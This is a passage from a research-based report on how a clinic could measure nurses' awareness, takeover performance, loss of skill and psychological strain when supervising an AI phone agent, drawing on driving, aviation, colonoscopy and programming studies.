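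Eye tracking records where people look. This is better evidence of attention than an open window because, as *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) points out, a developer can leave a pane open while looking elsewhere. But eye tracking doesn't show whether people understand what they see, and eye movements can be hard to interpret. In the coding experiment, people who fixed a defect paused their gaze fewer times per minute than people who missed one (147 against 167). Yet the sixteen people who fixed one defect and missed another paused about seven more times per minute on the task they got right. Time on the task separated success from failure better than heart and breathing measurements, which did not separate them at all. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.8, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect.

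Takeover tests measure what people do when control returns to them. *When Context Dominates* (2026) gave drivers in a simulator spoken requests to take control because of either a pedestrian or a crash ahead, and distracted them with different side tasks. Reaction time alone is a poor measure of a takeover, so *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) combined it with objective and subjective measures of how well the driver took over.

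In an invented example, one nurse starts speaking four seconds after the agent hands over a call, but she asks the patient to begin again and takes 95 seconds to arrange an urgent appointment. Another nurse reads the screen first, starts speaking after 15 seconds and arranges the appointment after 50. The clinic should measure the time until the nurse takes the correct action, because the first nurse spoke sooner even though she did not yet understand the situation.

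Some test calls should include no request for help. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) studied silent failures, in which a driving system fails without giving an alarm. A clinic could imitate this by having a nurse listen to a call in which the agent mishears "I can't see" as "I can see", and recording whether she steps in. A test that used only handovers would not show whether she notices such errors unprompted, because she knows from a handover that something needs attention.

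Freezing a call to ask probe questions interrupts the takeover, so the clinic should time takeovers on separate calls. Together, the two measures narrow down the cause of a bad result. A nurse who takes over slowly but answers the probes correctly may have trouble with the booking system, while one who also answers them wrongly probably lacks information.

### Does more automation always cost awareness?

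A clinic planning to give the agent more work will want to know whether its nurses will inevitably lose situational awareness. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the work, or if it took over a later stage, such as choosing what to do. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

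Routine performance improved with more automation (0.51), but performance after a breakdown got worse (−0.34). Awareness also fell on average (−0.29), but of the eleven experiments that measured it, it fell in only five, showed no clear change in four and rose in two. These declines seemed most likely when the machine moved from helping people analyse information to selecting the action. At the clinic, that resembles the difference between writing a summary and marking a call "no concern".

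Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to professionals at work, because only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, in military personnel or air traffic controllers, and found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own then-unpublished experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The operators' awareness rose as the system automated more of their procedures.

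This is a serious objection for anyone who has to assure a team of trained nurses, but three experiments that found no effect don't show that there is none. Of the five studies that Jamieson and Skraaning compare, only the one with air traffic controllers reports how well people did the main task when they had to do it by hand again. That study, the only one that bears directly on what happens when the clinic's agent fails, found no effect.

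The two sides also disagree about whether degrees of automation are worth measuring. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off between routine performance and failure, and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can answer some of David Kaber's doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to Kaber in the same debate, would consider abandoning the approach. They cite several airlines that dropped rigid definitions of automation levels because pilots switch features on and off in combinations that don't form a single scale. The clinic's agent doesn't fit a single scale either, because it advises on some calls and in effect decides others.

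Findings from driving research are mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some earlier studies that reported far more glances away from the road and some that reported no change in mental workload. The average from student experiments justifies testing for lost awareness, but the clinic can't use it to predict how much awareness its own nurses will lose.

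### Supervising one AI agent, or several

Most experiments with current AI agents involve programming. The one by Dissanayake and colleagues is unusually helpful because they traced where people went wrong in 71 tasks with a hidden defect. People did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of these tasks, but in 23 of the 65 it was general, such as rerunning the example supplied. Their checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks. In five of those 35, they did not realise what the evidence meant, which is a failure of comprehension rather than perception. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects.

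The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups were small. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, so programming skill seems to help more than experience with the agents. However, the experiment had no freeze probes, and some participants may have understood the situation well but trusted the tests.

Good task performance can also hide poor understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built websites with or without a coding agent, then answered questions about their own code and extended it without help. Novices who used the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

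People who supervise several agents at once must also keep track of which one needs attention. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers two sets of six small programming jobs to divide among several coding agents. For one set, the developers had a planning tool, activity logs and a dashboard that showed which agents had finished or needed input.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
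|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. Developers had a better sense of when to step in, but were no more successful when they did, and nine of the sixteen found the agents' work no easier to verify. The awareness scores are self-ratings, and the developers did not have to review the code, so the study can't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake. The developers also used the tool to run more agents. A clinic that gave nurses a similar dashboard might likewise be tempted to let the agent phone more patients at once.

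*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, whose agents did fairly small jobs. These results look better than they should as a guide to nursing, because the developers could ignore an agent while it worked and review the result later. A nurse who takes over a call has a worried patient waiting for an answer, and if two patients need her at once, one of them has to wait. The clinic should include simultaneous calls in its tests, just as the experiment with two ground robots scheduled a demanding task for each robot at the same moment.

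### Explanations, alerts and keeping people active

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review, found that explaining what a machine is doing tends to improve people's awareness and performance, but some types of explanation add mental demands or help with one task and not another. People also need time to read the explanations. Those who supervised the web agent found this difficult because they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

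Telling people what the machine intends to do may be more useful than telling them everything it has done. In *From Awareness to Intent*, interfaces designed to help drivers anticipate events were associated with more successful takeovers after silent failures, and drivers' self-rated awareness accounted for most of this association. This supports the idea that people recover better when they can anticipate problems. But drivers who have just avoided a crash may rate their awareness higher in hindsight, so freeze probes would have provided stronger evidence.

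The clinic also has to measure how long a nurse takes to catch up on the conversation. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that adults read about 238 words a minute, so a nurse would need about two and a half minutes to read a 600-word transcript while the patient waited. Two lines would be more useful, one quoting the symptoms in the patient's own words and the other stating what the agent has promised and will do next.

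Alerts take less time to read, and they work best when the machine can detect its own problem. Participants in the coding experiment readily recognised defects that made the standard tests fail, but these visible failures seem to have made them more vigilant only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive. People can also ignore alerts. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code from an agent despite an explicit warning.

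Keeping people active most directly addresses the cause that Endsley and Kiris proposed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) examined intermediate divisions of work between person and computer as a way to keep the operator involved. The drawback is that the machine saves less time. Some involvement may also be just busywork, since most of the defects in the coding experiment got through despite extra checking.

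The clinic could try a small version of this by asking nurses to repeat the main symptoms to the patient before doing anything else: "Your eye has hurt since Sunday and your sight is foggier, is that right?" This takes about ten seconds, makes the nurse process the information and lets the patient correct the agent. No experiment described here has tested it, but the clinic could easily do so by having nurses repeat the symptoms in half of the simulated calls, then comparing the two halves on the nurses' answers to the three questions and the time they take to arrange the right appointment.

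## Measuring loss of skill

A nurse who works well with the agent may do badly without it. If the agent fails for a week, the clinic's nurses have to make all 400 calls themselves, and some may not have made a routine call for a year. The clinic can work out how much they have forgotten only if it knows how good they were before.

### What counts as a lost skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, because a machine now does the work that maintained it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about lung procedures, defines it in much the same way and gives reduced independent practice as the cause. Other changes can look identical to deskilling when a person works without the machine.

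| What happened | Example at the clinic | How the clinic could tell |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse lost a skill | She no longer thinks to ask whether light hurts the eye | She does worse than in her own earlier test, and needs practice to recover |
| She never learned it | She joined after the agent did and has never made a routine call | She does worse than new nurses did before the agent arrived |
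| She learned the wrong skill | She listens for the words that make the agent pass on a call | She misses the same patients as the agent |
| She changed her habits | She is used to having help, so she asks fewer questions | She does well when she knows it is a test, or after a few days without the agent |

Researchers don't always distinguish between losing a skill, never learning it, and becoming careless in using it. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, for example, uses "deskilling" for trainees who may never develop the ability to spot abnormal tissue. Employers have to make the distinction because a refresher course won't help someone who never learned the skill, and a nurse who has only become careless needs neither a refresher nor initial training.

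A drop in performance when the machine is removed does not prove that anyone has lost a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite a study of consultants whose AI-assisted gains in data science disappeared when they lost access to the AI. The consultants may only have returned to their earlier level of performance. Loss of skill should be measured against how people performed before they began using the machine.

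### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers.

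Towards the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

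| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, and the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points. No other change in the table was statistically significant. The endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, but these were so rare that the study could not rule out a fall of nearly half.

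On days with AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies. This was about three percentage points higher than on days without AI, but lower than the 28.4% the endoscopists had achieved before AI was introduced. Comparing only the days with and without AI would miss this decline. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the trials in favour of AI made this mistake, because their unaided endoscopists may already have got worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial had used AI before.

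### Is it really lost skill?

Patients were not randomly assigned to the months before or after AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. The most obvious candidate is workload, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that rushed or tired doctors may have found less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, but this doesn't rule out workload as a cause of the drop. They also had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap.

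The mix of patients also changed. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result, so neither explains the fall. But the centres had no record of why over a third of the patients were examined, and Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably remain.

A few endoscopists also had a large influence on the result. The detection rate of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. This is weak evidence that AI affects women more, but something specific to a few people, or to the centres where they worked, could explain most of the fall.

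Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months. The study's data support his doubt, because the endoscopists did only 18% fewer unaided colonoscopies in the second period than in the first. A change of habit therefore explains the fall better than lack of practice.

Some laboratory evidence is consistent with the Polish result. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that it is still uncertain whether changes in gaze or focus explain the Polish result.

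The journal published several letters about the study. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically, which would mean they are learning the wrong skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the study. They call the change "skill reallocation" because endoscopists who no longer have to watch every frame might pay more attention to seeing all of the bowel wall, or to deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

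This could be true, but nobody measured those other tasks, and detection with AI was no better than it had been without AI a few months earlier. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way to generate hypotheses. They also agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, growths that take more effort to spot and were not included in the study's detection rate.

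### Studies since then

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of the Polish study's finding. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The newer one followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

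| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients, neither group showed a significant change between the first phase and the last.

A finding of no significant change does not show that there was no change. From the raw counts, the true change in the experienced group could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. A fall of two to five points would therefore fit both this study and the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a five-point change, but the standard sample-size formula gives about 1,370.

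The two studies also measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after endoscopists stop using AI, as it would if they had only changed their habits. Pedersen and colleagues also did not count growths under 5 millimetres, so they could not have detected a loss that affected only those.

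A three-year study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in detection without AI, though Pedersen and colleagues note that endoscopists may improve over such a long period anyway. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract them with trivial growths. This remains a suspicion because the study was observational, but an assessor who tracks only the total number of detections could miss such a change.

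### What pilots forget

Some skills last much longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off, yet the group mostly flew accurately by hand. Their main difficulty was holding the right speed after abandoning a landing. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they strayed from that speed in 12 of 32 cases.

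The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the computer that normally keeps track of the route. They could still operate the older radio equipment, but several lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven of the 16 misplaced the point where they should abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one pilot made no significant navigation error.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When the altimeter was wrong, every pilot noticed a problem, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five drifted from their assigned altitude.

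The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how much any of them had forgotten. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in the older kind of navigation, but nobody had their scores from that training. Mengelkoch and colleagues did have a baseline in a 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe. They trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight got significantly worse.

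A pilot supervising automation can keep thinking about the task, so supervising differs from not flying at all. Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator made more navigation errors, and Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along with the automation keep their skills. Causation could also run the other way, since pilots who find navigation hard may be more inclined to stop thinking about it.

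If nurses lose skills the way pilots do, then after a year with the agent they will still know how to use the phone system and calm a worried patient. They are more likely to lose the ability to choose the next question and to notice when two answers don't fit together.

### Learning to program with AI

New staff have no skill to lose yet. Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers write two short programs with a code library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

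According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The twelve who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged under 40% on the quiz, while another twelve, who asked it for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions, averaged 65% or more. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen the better way. They also took the quiz straight after the task, and a gap measured after an hour might shrink or grow over a year.

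*(Im)Paired Programming* also concluded that coding agents harm understanding, although they improve productivity. Neither experiment measured deskilling. Their results suggest that even if a clinic's experienced nurses keep their skills, the clinic could lose those skills when they retire, because newer nurses haven't learned them. This would be a problem for the whole profession if it happened at other clinics too.

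### How to test for it

The clinic should test the skills that matter when the agent fails. Its nurses would then have to question a patient, judge how urgent the problem is and decide what to do. They also need these skills when the agent is working but wrong. There is little point in testing whether they can book appointments, because they will keep doing that whatever happens.

The clinic then needs **a baseline from before the agent starts work**, because it can't measure one afterwards. Actors could play patients over the phone, using cases whose symptoms and correct answers a surgeon has approved. An assessor would score whether each nurse asked the important questions and chose the right level of urgency.

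The clinic would repeat the test without the agent after perhaps three, six and twelve months. The cases should be new but equally hard, and the person scoring the recordings should not know when the nurse made them. To separate skill from habit, the clinic could also include some actors' calls in an ordinary day when the agent is off, after telling nurses that it will do this at some point. A nurse who does well in the announced test but misses symptoms on the ordinary day still has the skill and isn't using it.

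Finally, the clinic needs **a comparison group**, such as nurses at another clinic that hasn't bought the agent. Suppose the scores of the clinic's nurses fall from 85% to 75% while the other nurses' scores fall from 84% to 80%. Four of the ten points probably have some other cause, such as harder cases or a busy winter. In Poland, data from a few centres without AI would have shown whether detection fell there too after the screening programme stopped.

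Van de Sande and colleagues recommend reporting performance with and without AI separately. In the Polish study, for example, a single average for the later period would have hidden the difference between 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it.

### How many cases it takes

Skill tests need a lot of cases, because detection rates vary by chance. The number in each period depends on the rate before, *p*₁, and the rate after, *p*₂:

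*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80%. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the required sample is 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036, or about 820 colonoscopies in each period. The Polish study had somewhat fewer, so it had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

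One endoscopist's record rarely includes enough colonoscopies to detect a loss of skill. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each in the period before AI, so one of them would take nearly five years to reach 820. With 100 colonoscopies before AI and 100 after, a hospital could reliably detect only a fall of more than half in the endoscopist's detection rate, from 28.4% to about 13%.

Detecting a three-point fall takes about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period, while detecting a ten-point fall takes fewer than 300. Adding a comparison group roughly doubles the number needed in each group, because the comparison group has its own random variation. A six-point fall then takes about 1,700 colonoscopies per group in each period.

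The clinic can't use its ordinary calls for this because only one patient in 40 has a problem, so 820 calls would include only about 20 patients with one. Simulated calls are more efficient because every one can include a problem. If the clinic has six nurses (another invented figure) who get 85% of cases right at first, it needs about 250 answers per round to detect a fall to 75%, or about 41 cases per nurse. Detecting a fall to 65% would take about 12 cases each. These figures treat every answer as independent. If some nurses are much better than others, the clinic may need more cases, but it can reduce the number by comparing each nurse with her own earlier score.

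### Is the tool still worth having?

A tool may make people worse without it and still leave patients better off. Suppose people use it in a share *f* of cases. Compared with performance before the tool arrived, it brings a gain *g* when it is on and a loss *d* when it is off. The team gains overall only if

*f* × *g* > (1 − *f*) × *d*

or, rearranged for a tool that brings some gain, if *f* is greater than *d* ÷ (*g* + *d*).

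Zhou reports that across 44 randomised trials, endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of eight percentage points. The table combines several values of *g* with the Polish loss of six points.

| Assumption | Gain with AI | Share of cases that must use AI |
|---|---|---|
| The trials measured the gain correctly | 8 points | More than 43% |
| The trials' unaided endoscopists had already lost 3 points | 5 points | More than 55% |
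| They had already lost 6 points | 2 points | More than 75% |
| AI performs as it did in the Polish centres | −3 points | No share is enough |

The last row describes Poland, where detection across all colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 24.0%, though AI may not have been the cause. The other rows mix results from different countries and patients, so they show how sensitive the answer is and are not targets for any hospital. Zhou's hospital tried AI for three months, found no significant benefit and stopped using it.

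The formula is a poor guide when a machine fails only rarely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the clinic's nurses used to catch 85% of problems, the team with the agent catches 87%, and the agent fails for one week a year. The nurses' unaided rate would have to fall by more than 102 percentage points to cancel the gain, which is impossible. By this calculation, the clinic should keep the agent even if its nurses could no longer recognise any problem. But in the week of the failure, those nurses would miss all ten patients with problems, whereas they would once have caught eight or nine. The clinic therefore has to set a minimum standard for unaided work as well as compare averages.

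The formula also treats *g* as fixed. Nurses who can no longer assess a patient are worse at catching the agent's mistakes, so the gain may shrink as their skill declines.

### Practising without the machine

Scheduled practice is the most popular remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov propose such sessions for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial of this approach.

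The little evidence available on whether practice preserves skill isn't encouraging. The Polish centres in effect had plenty of unaided practice, since 47% of the colonoscopies counted after AI was introduced were done without it, but detection in those colonoscopies still fell. In the 747 simulator, pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for new ones. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because it had only 16 pilots and relied on their own reports of how much they had practised.

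Casner and colleagues still recommend more frequent practice of navigation and fault-finding, perhaps on a computer. They also suggest training pilots to follow the automation more actively, but wonder whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. Budzyń and colleagues mention techniques that prompt people to think for themselves before accepting a machine's answer. These techniques could help the clinic if its nurses have become careless, but would do little for a nurse who has forgotten what to ask.

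The content of the practice matters as much as the amount. A nurse who makes five routine calls a week will speak to a patient with a problem about once every eight weeks, and may not learn whether she judged it correctly. One simulated call a week with a hidden problem, followed by a surgeon's comments, would give her eight times as much practice at recognising problems. The clinic could give these calls to a random half of its nurses and compare the two groups after six months. Six nurses are too few for a firm answer, so several clinics with the same agent would have to pool their results.

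## Assessing psychological harm

Practice calls with hidden problems would maintain the nurses' skills, but they would also add worrying calls to a week that may already have too many. The clinic therefore has to assess how the work affects its nurses as well as how well they perform. It also has to consider people who don't use the machine.

Safe Work Australia, which drafts the model safety laws that most Australian states adopt, warns in *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) that flawed digital systems may frustrate customers and patients, who then behave badly towards staff. At the clinic, a survey of the nurses alone would miss the effects on patients. A patient whom the agent has misheard three times may shout at the receptionist, and another may lie awake because she told a machine about her pain and nobody rang back.

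### How the work causes strain

A machine that takes the easy cases can leave people with the hard ones, as in the warning about Dora, the NHS's automated phone assistant. Safe Work Australia's fact sheet lists this as a cause of fatigue, and an Australian government guide for employers makes the same point, according to UA.News' *Australia unveils AI workplace guidelines*. These are official warnings rather than measurements. If the invented clinic had six nurses, each would get one or two calls a week about a real problem, about as many as before, but if it had three, each would get three.

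Work may also speed up without anyone ordering it. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Ranganathan and Ye describe eight months at a US technology company with about 200 employees. People who used AI worked faster, took on more kinds of task and let work spread into more of the day. The study covers one company and did not measure anyone's health, but it suggests that workers don't necessarily use the time a tool saves to rest.

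Supervising a machine can be stressful, even when it looks restful. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews laboratory research on watching for rare events. A nurse who reads 320 summaries to find one mistake is doing this kind of work. She could be bored on Friday afternoon and overloaded on Monday morning, and her average workload for the week would hide both.

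People cope better with demanding work if they have some say in how they do it, according to a model that the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed in 1979. The agent reduces the nurses' say because it decides which patients reach them and when. Safe Work Australia notes that workers may also be responsible for a system's decisions without having the authority to override them.

This lack of authority can also cause moral distress, which the philosopher Andrew Jameton described in 1984 as knowing the right thing to do when one's institution makes it nearly impossible. Suppose the clinic reserves same-day appointments for patients whom the agent passes on. A nurse who thinks a patient marked "no concern" needs one has to break the rule or leave the patient waiting. Permission to overrule the agent would help her, but a lighter workload wouldn't. Researchers have studied moral distress among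 nurses for decades, but the case for linking it to AI still rests largely on hypothetical examples like this one.

Finally, people who spend more time with machines may spend less with each other. In an early study, *No Person Is an Island* (2023), Tang and colleagues followed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company for three weeks. Those who interacted with AI more often were lonelier, slept worse and drank more after work, but they also helped their colleagues more. Family members reported on the sleep and drinking, so those results don't depend only on self-reports.

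Because busy or lonely people might use AI more to begin with, Tang and colleagues also told half of 126 property consultants in Indonesia to use AI as much as possible for three days, and the other half not to use it. The results were similar, except that drinking did not rise. Three days is too short to show lasting harm, and these studies predate today's conversational agents, which might make people feel less lonely or give them even fewer reasons to talk to a colleague.

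### Studies that find relief, and one that doesn't

The best evidence that AI can reduce strain comes from studies of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 doctors and other practitioners at six US health systems. The share who reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with the software. The study had no comparison group, so novelty or a quieter month may explain part of the fall.

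Afshar and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*. They gave similar software to 66 practitioners in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Exhaustion and detachment from work fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.25 to 0.62. Professional fulfilment did not clearly improve. Participants knew whether they had the software, which could have influenced their answers.

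Liu and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists in 1,143 Chinese hospitals for *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024). Burnout affected 40.9% of those who regularly used AI and 38.6% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of burnout were 20% higher among AI users. Because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether AI caused burnout or overstretched hospitals were more likely to buy AI.

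The difference may arise because note-taking software removes a chore that many clinicians dislike and leaves the conversations with patients to them, whereas software that reads scans gives radiologists more output to check. The clinic's agent writes notes too, but it also takes over the easy conversations and produces 320 summaries to review. The clinic therefore can't cite the note-taking studies as evidence that its nurses will feel better.

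### A structured analysis of psychological harm

STPA, the method the clinic used to find its hazards, also works for psychological harm if the analyst includes people's states of mind. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2024) adapted it for self-driving cars in *Foundations for the psychological safety of human and autonomous vehicles interaction*. They define psychological safety as the absence of unacceptable psychological risk from using or misusing the automation. Management researchers use the same phrase to mean that members of a team can speak honestly without fear.

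*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten overlapping components of the 2024 version to four: trust, perceived control (which includes workload), predictability, and perceived support, such as explanations and warnings. The analyst asks what a person could lose under each component and rates how severe the loss would be.

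| Component | Examples of losses | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Loss of trust in the vehicle | S3 |
| Trust | Stress | S1 |
| Perceived control | Loss of perceived control | S2 |
| Predictability | Surprise | S1 |
| Predictability | Shock | S3 |
| Perceived support | Loss of perceived support | S1 |

In the 2024 version, severity depends on how long the effect lasts. S1 covers short-term effects, such as a faster heartbeat, S2 covers medium-term strain, and S3 covers long-term conditions, such as depression. The analyst combines severity with how often people face the situation and how controllable it is to assign a level from A to D, where D requires the strictest safeguards.

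In the 2026 example, a car turns into a narrow street at dawn. A pedestrian and a dog step out from between parked cars, see the car and stop. The car could steer round them but brakes abruptly, and its occupant worries that another car will hit them from behind. Nobody is injured, so an analysis of physical harm might find little to correct. Sirgabsou and colleagues trace the abrupt stop to possible causes such as a misread situation. They assign level C to the stop and level B to the car's failure to explain it. Their remedies include explaining unexpected behaviour at the time and afterwards.

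The clinic could assess the action "the agent passes a call to a nurse" in the same way. This action might be psychologically unsafe if the agent sends five frightened patients in a row to the same nurse, who then loses any sense of control over her shift. The clinic could require the agent to spread such calls among the nurses and let a nurse pause her own queue. A second nurse would then need to cover the pause, because otherwise protecting the first nurse might delay a patient with an infection.

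The framework is more useful for deciding what to ask about psychological harm than for scoring it. Its severity ratings are inconsistent: fear or anxiety is rated S3 under trust and perceived control but S2 under predictability. Sirgabsou and colleagues acknowledge that the four components probably affect one another, and they have applied the revised version to only one invented scenario. The 2024 version is also most suited to immediate effects and assumes a person in an average state of mind, which excludes a nurse already close to burnout, the person the clinic most needs to protect.

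### Is a loss of trust a harm?

The S3 rating puts losing trust in a car in the same class as depression. If people often face a situation that is hard to control, the 2024 table requires level D for an S3 loss but only level B for an S1 loss.

One reason to count lost trust as a harm is that STPA lets the people concerned decide which losses matter to them. Sirgabsou and colleagues also point out that people may use a vehicle they fear because it is useful, and depending every day on something one distrusts is unpleasant. But the harm in that case is the fear, which the framework already lists separately.

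Trust can also fall for good reasons. A nurse who learns that the agent mishears certain accents trusts it less because they understand it better. If the clinic recorded this as a harm, it could try to restore trust by giving the agent a warmer voice, and the nurse might start accepting its mistakes again. The revised framework partly guards against this, because it also requires the car to make its limitations clear. But it calls for friendly messages too, and much of the motivation for it is public acceptance of self-driving cars.

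Restoring the person's trust would not by itself make her better off if the agent still mishears patients. The clinic should therefore treat lost trust as a warning sign, and find out whether the agent has got worse and whether anyone is distressed at having to use it.

### Workplace law and standards

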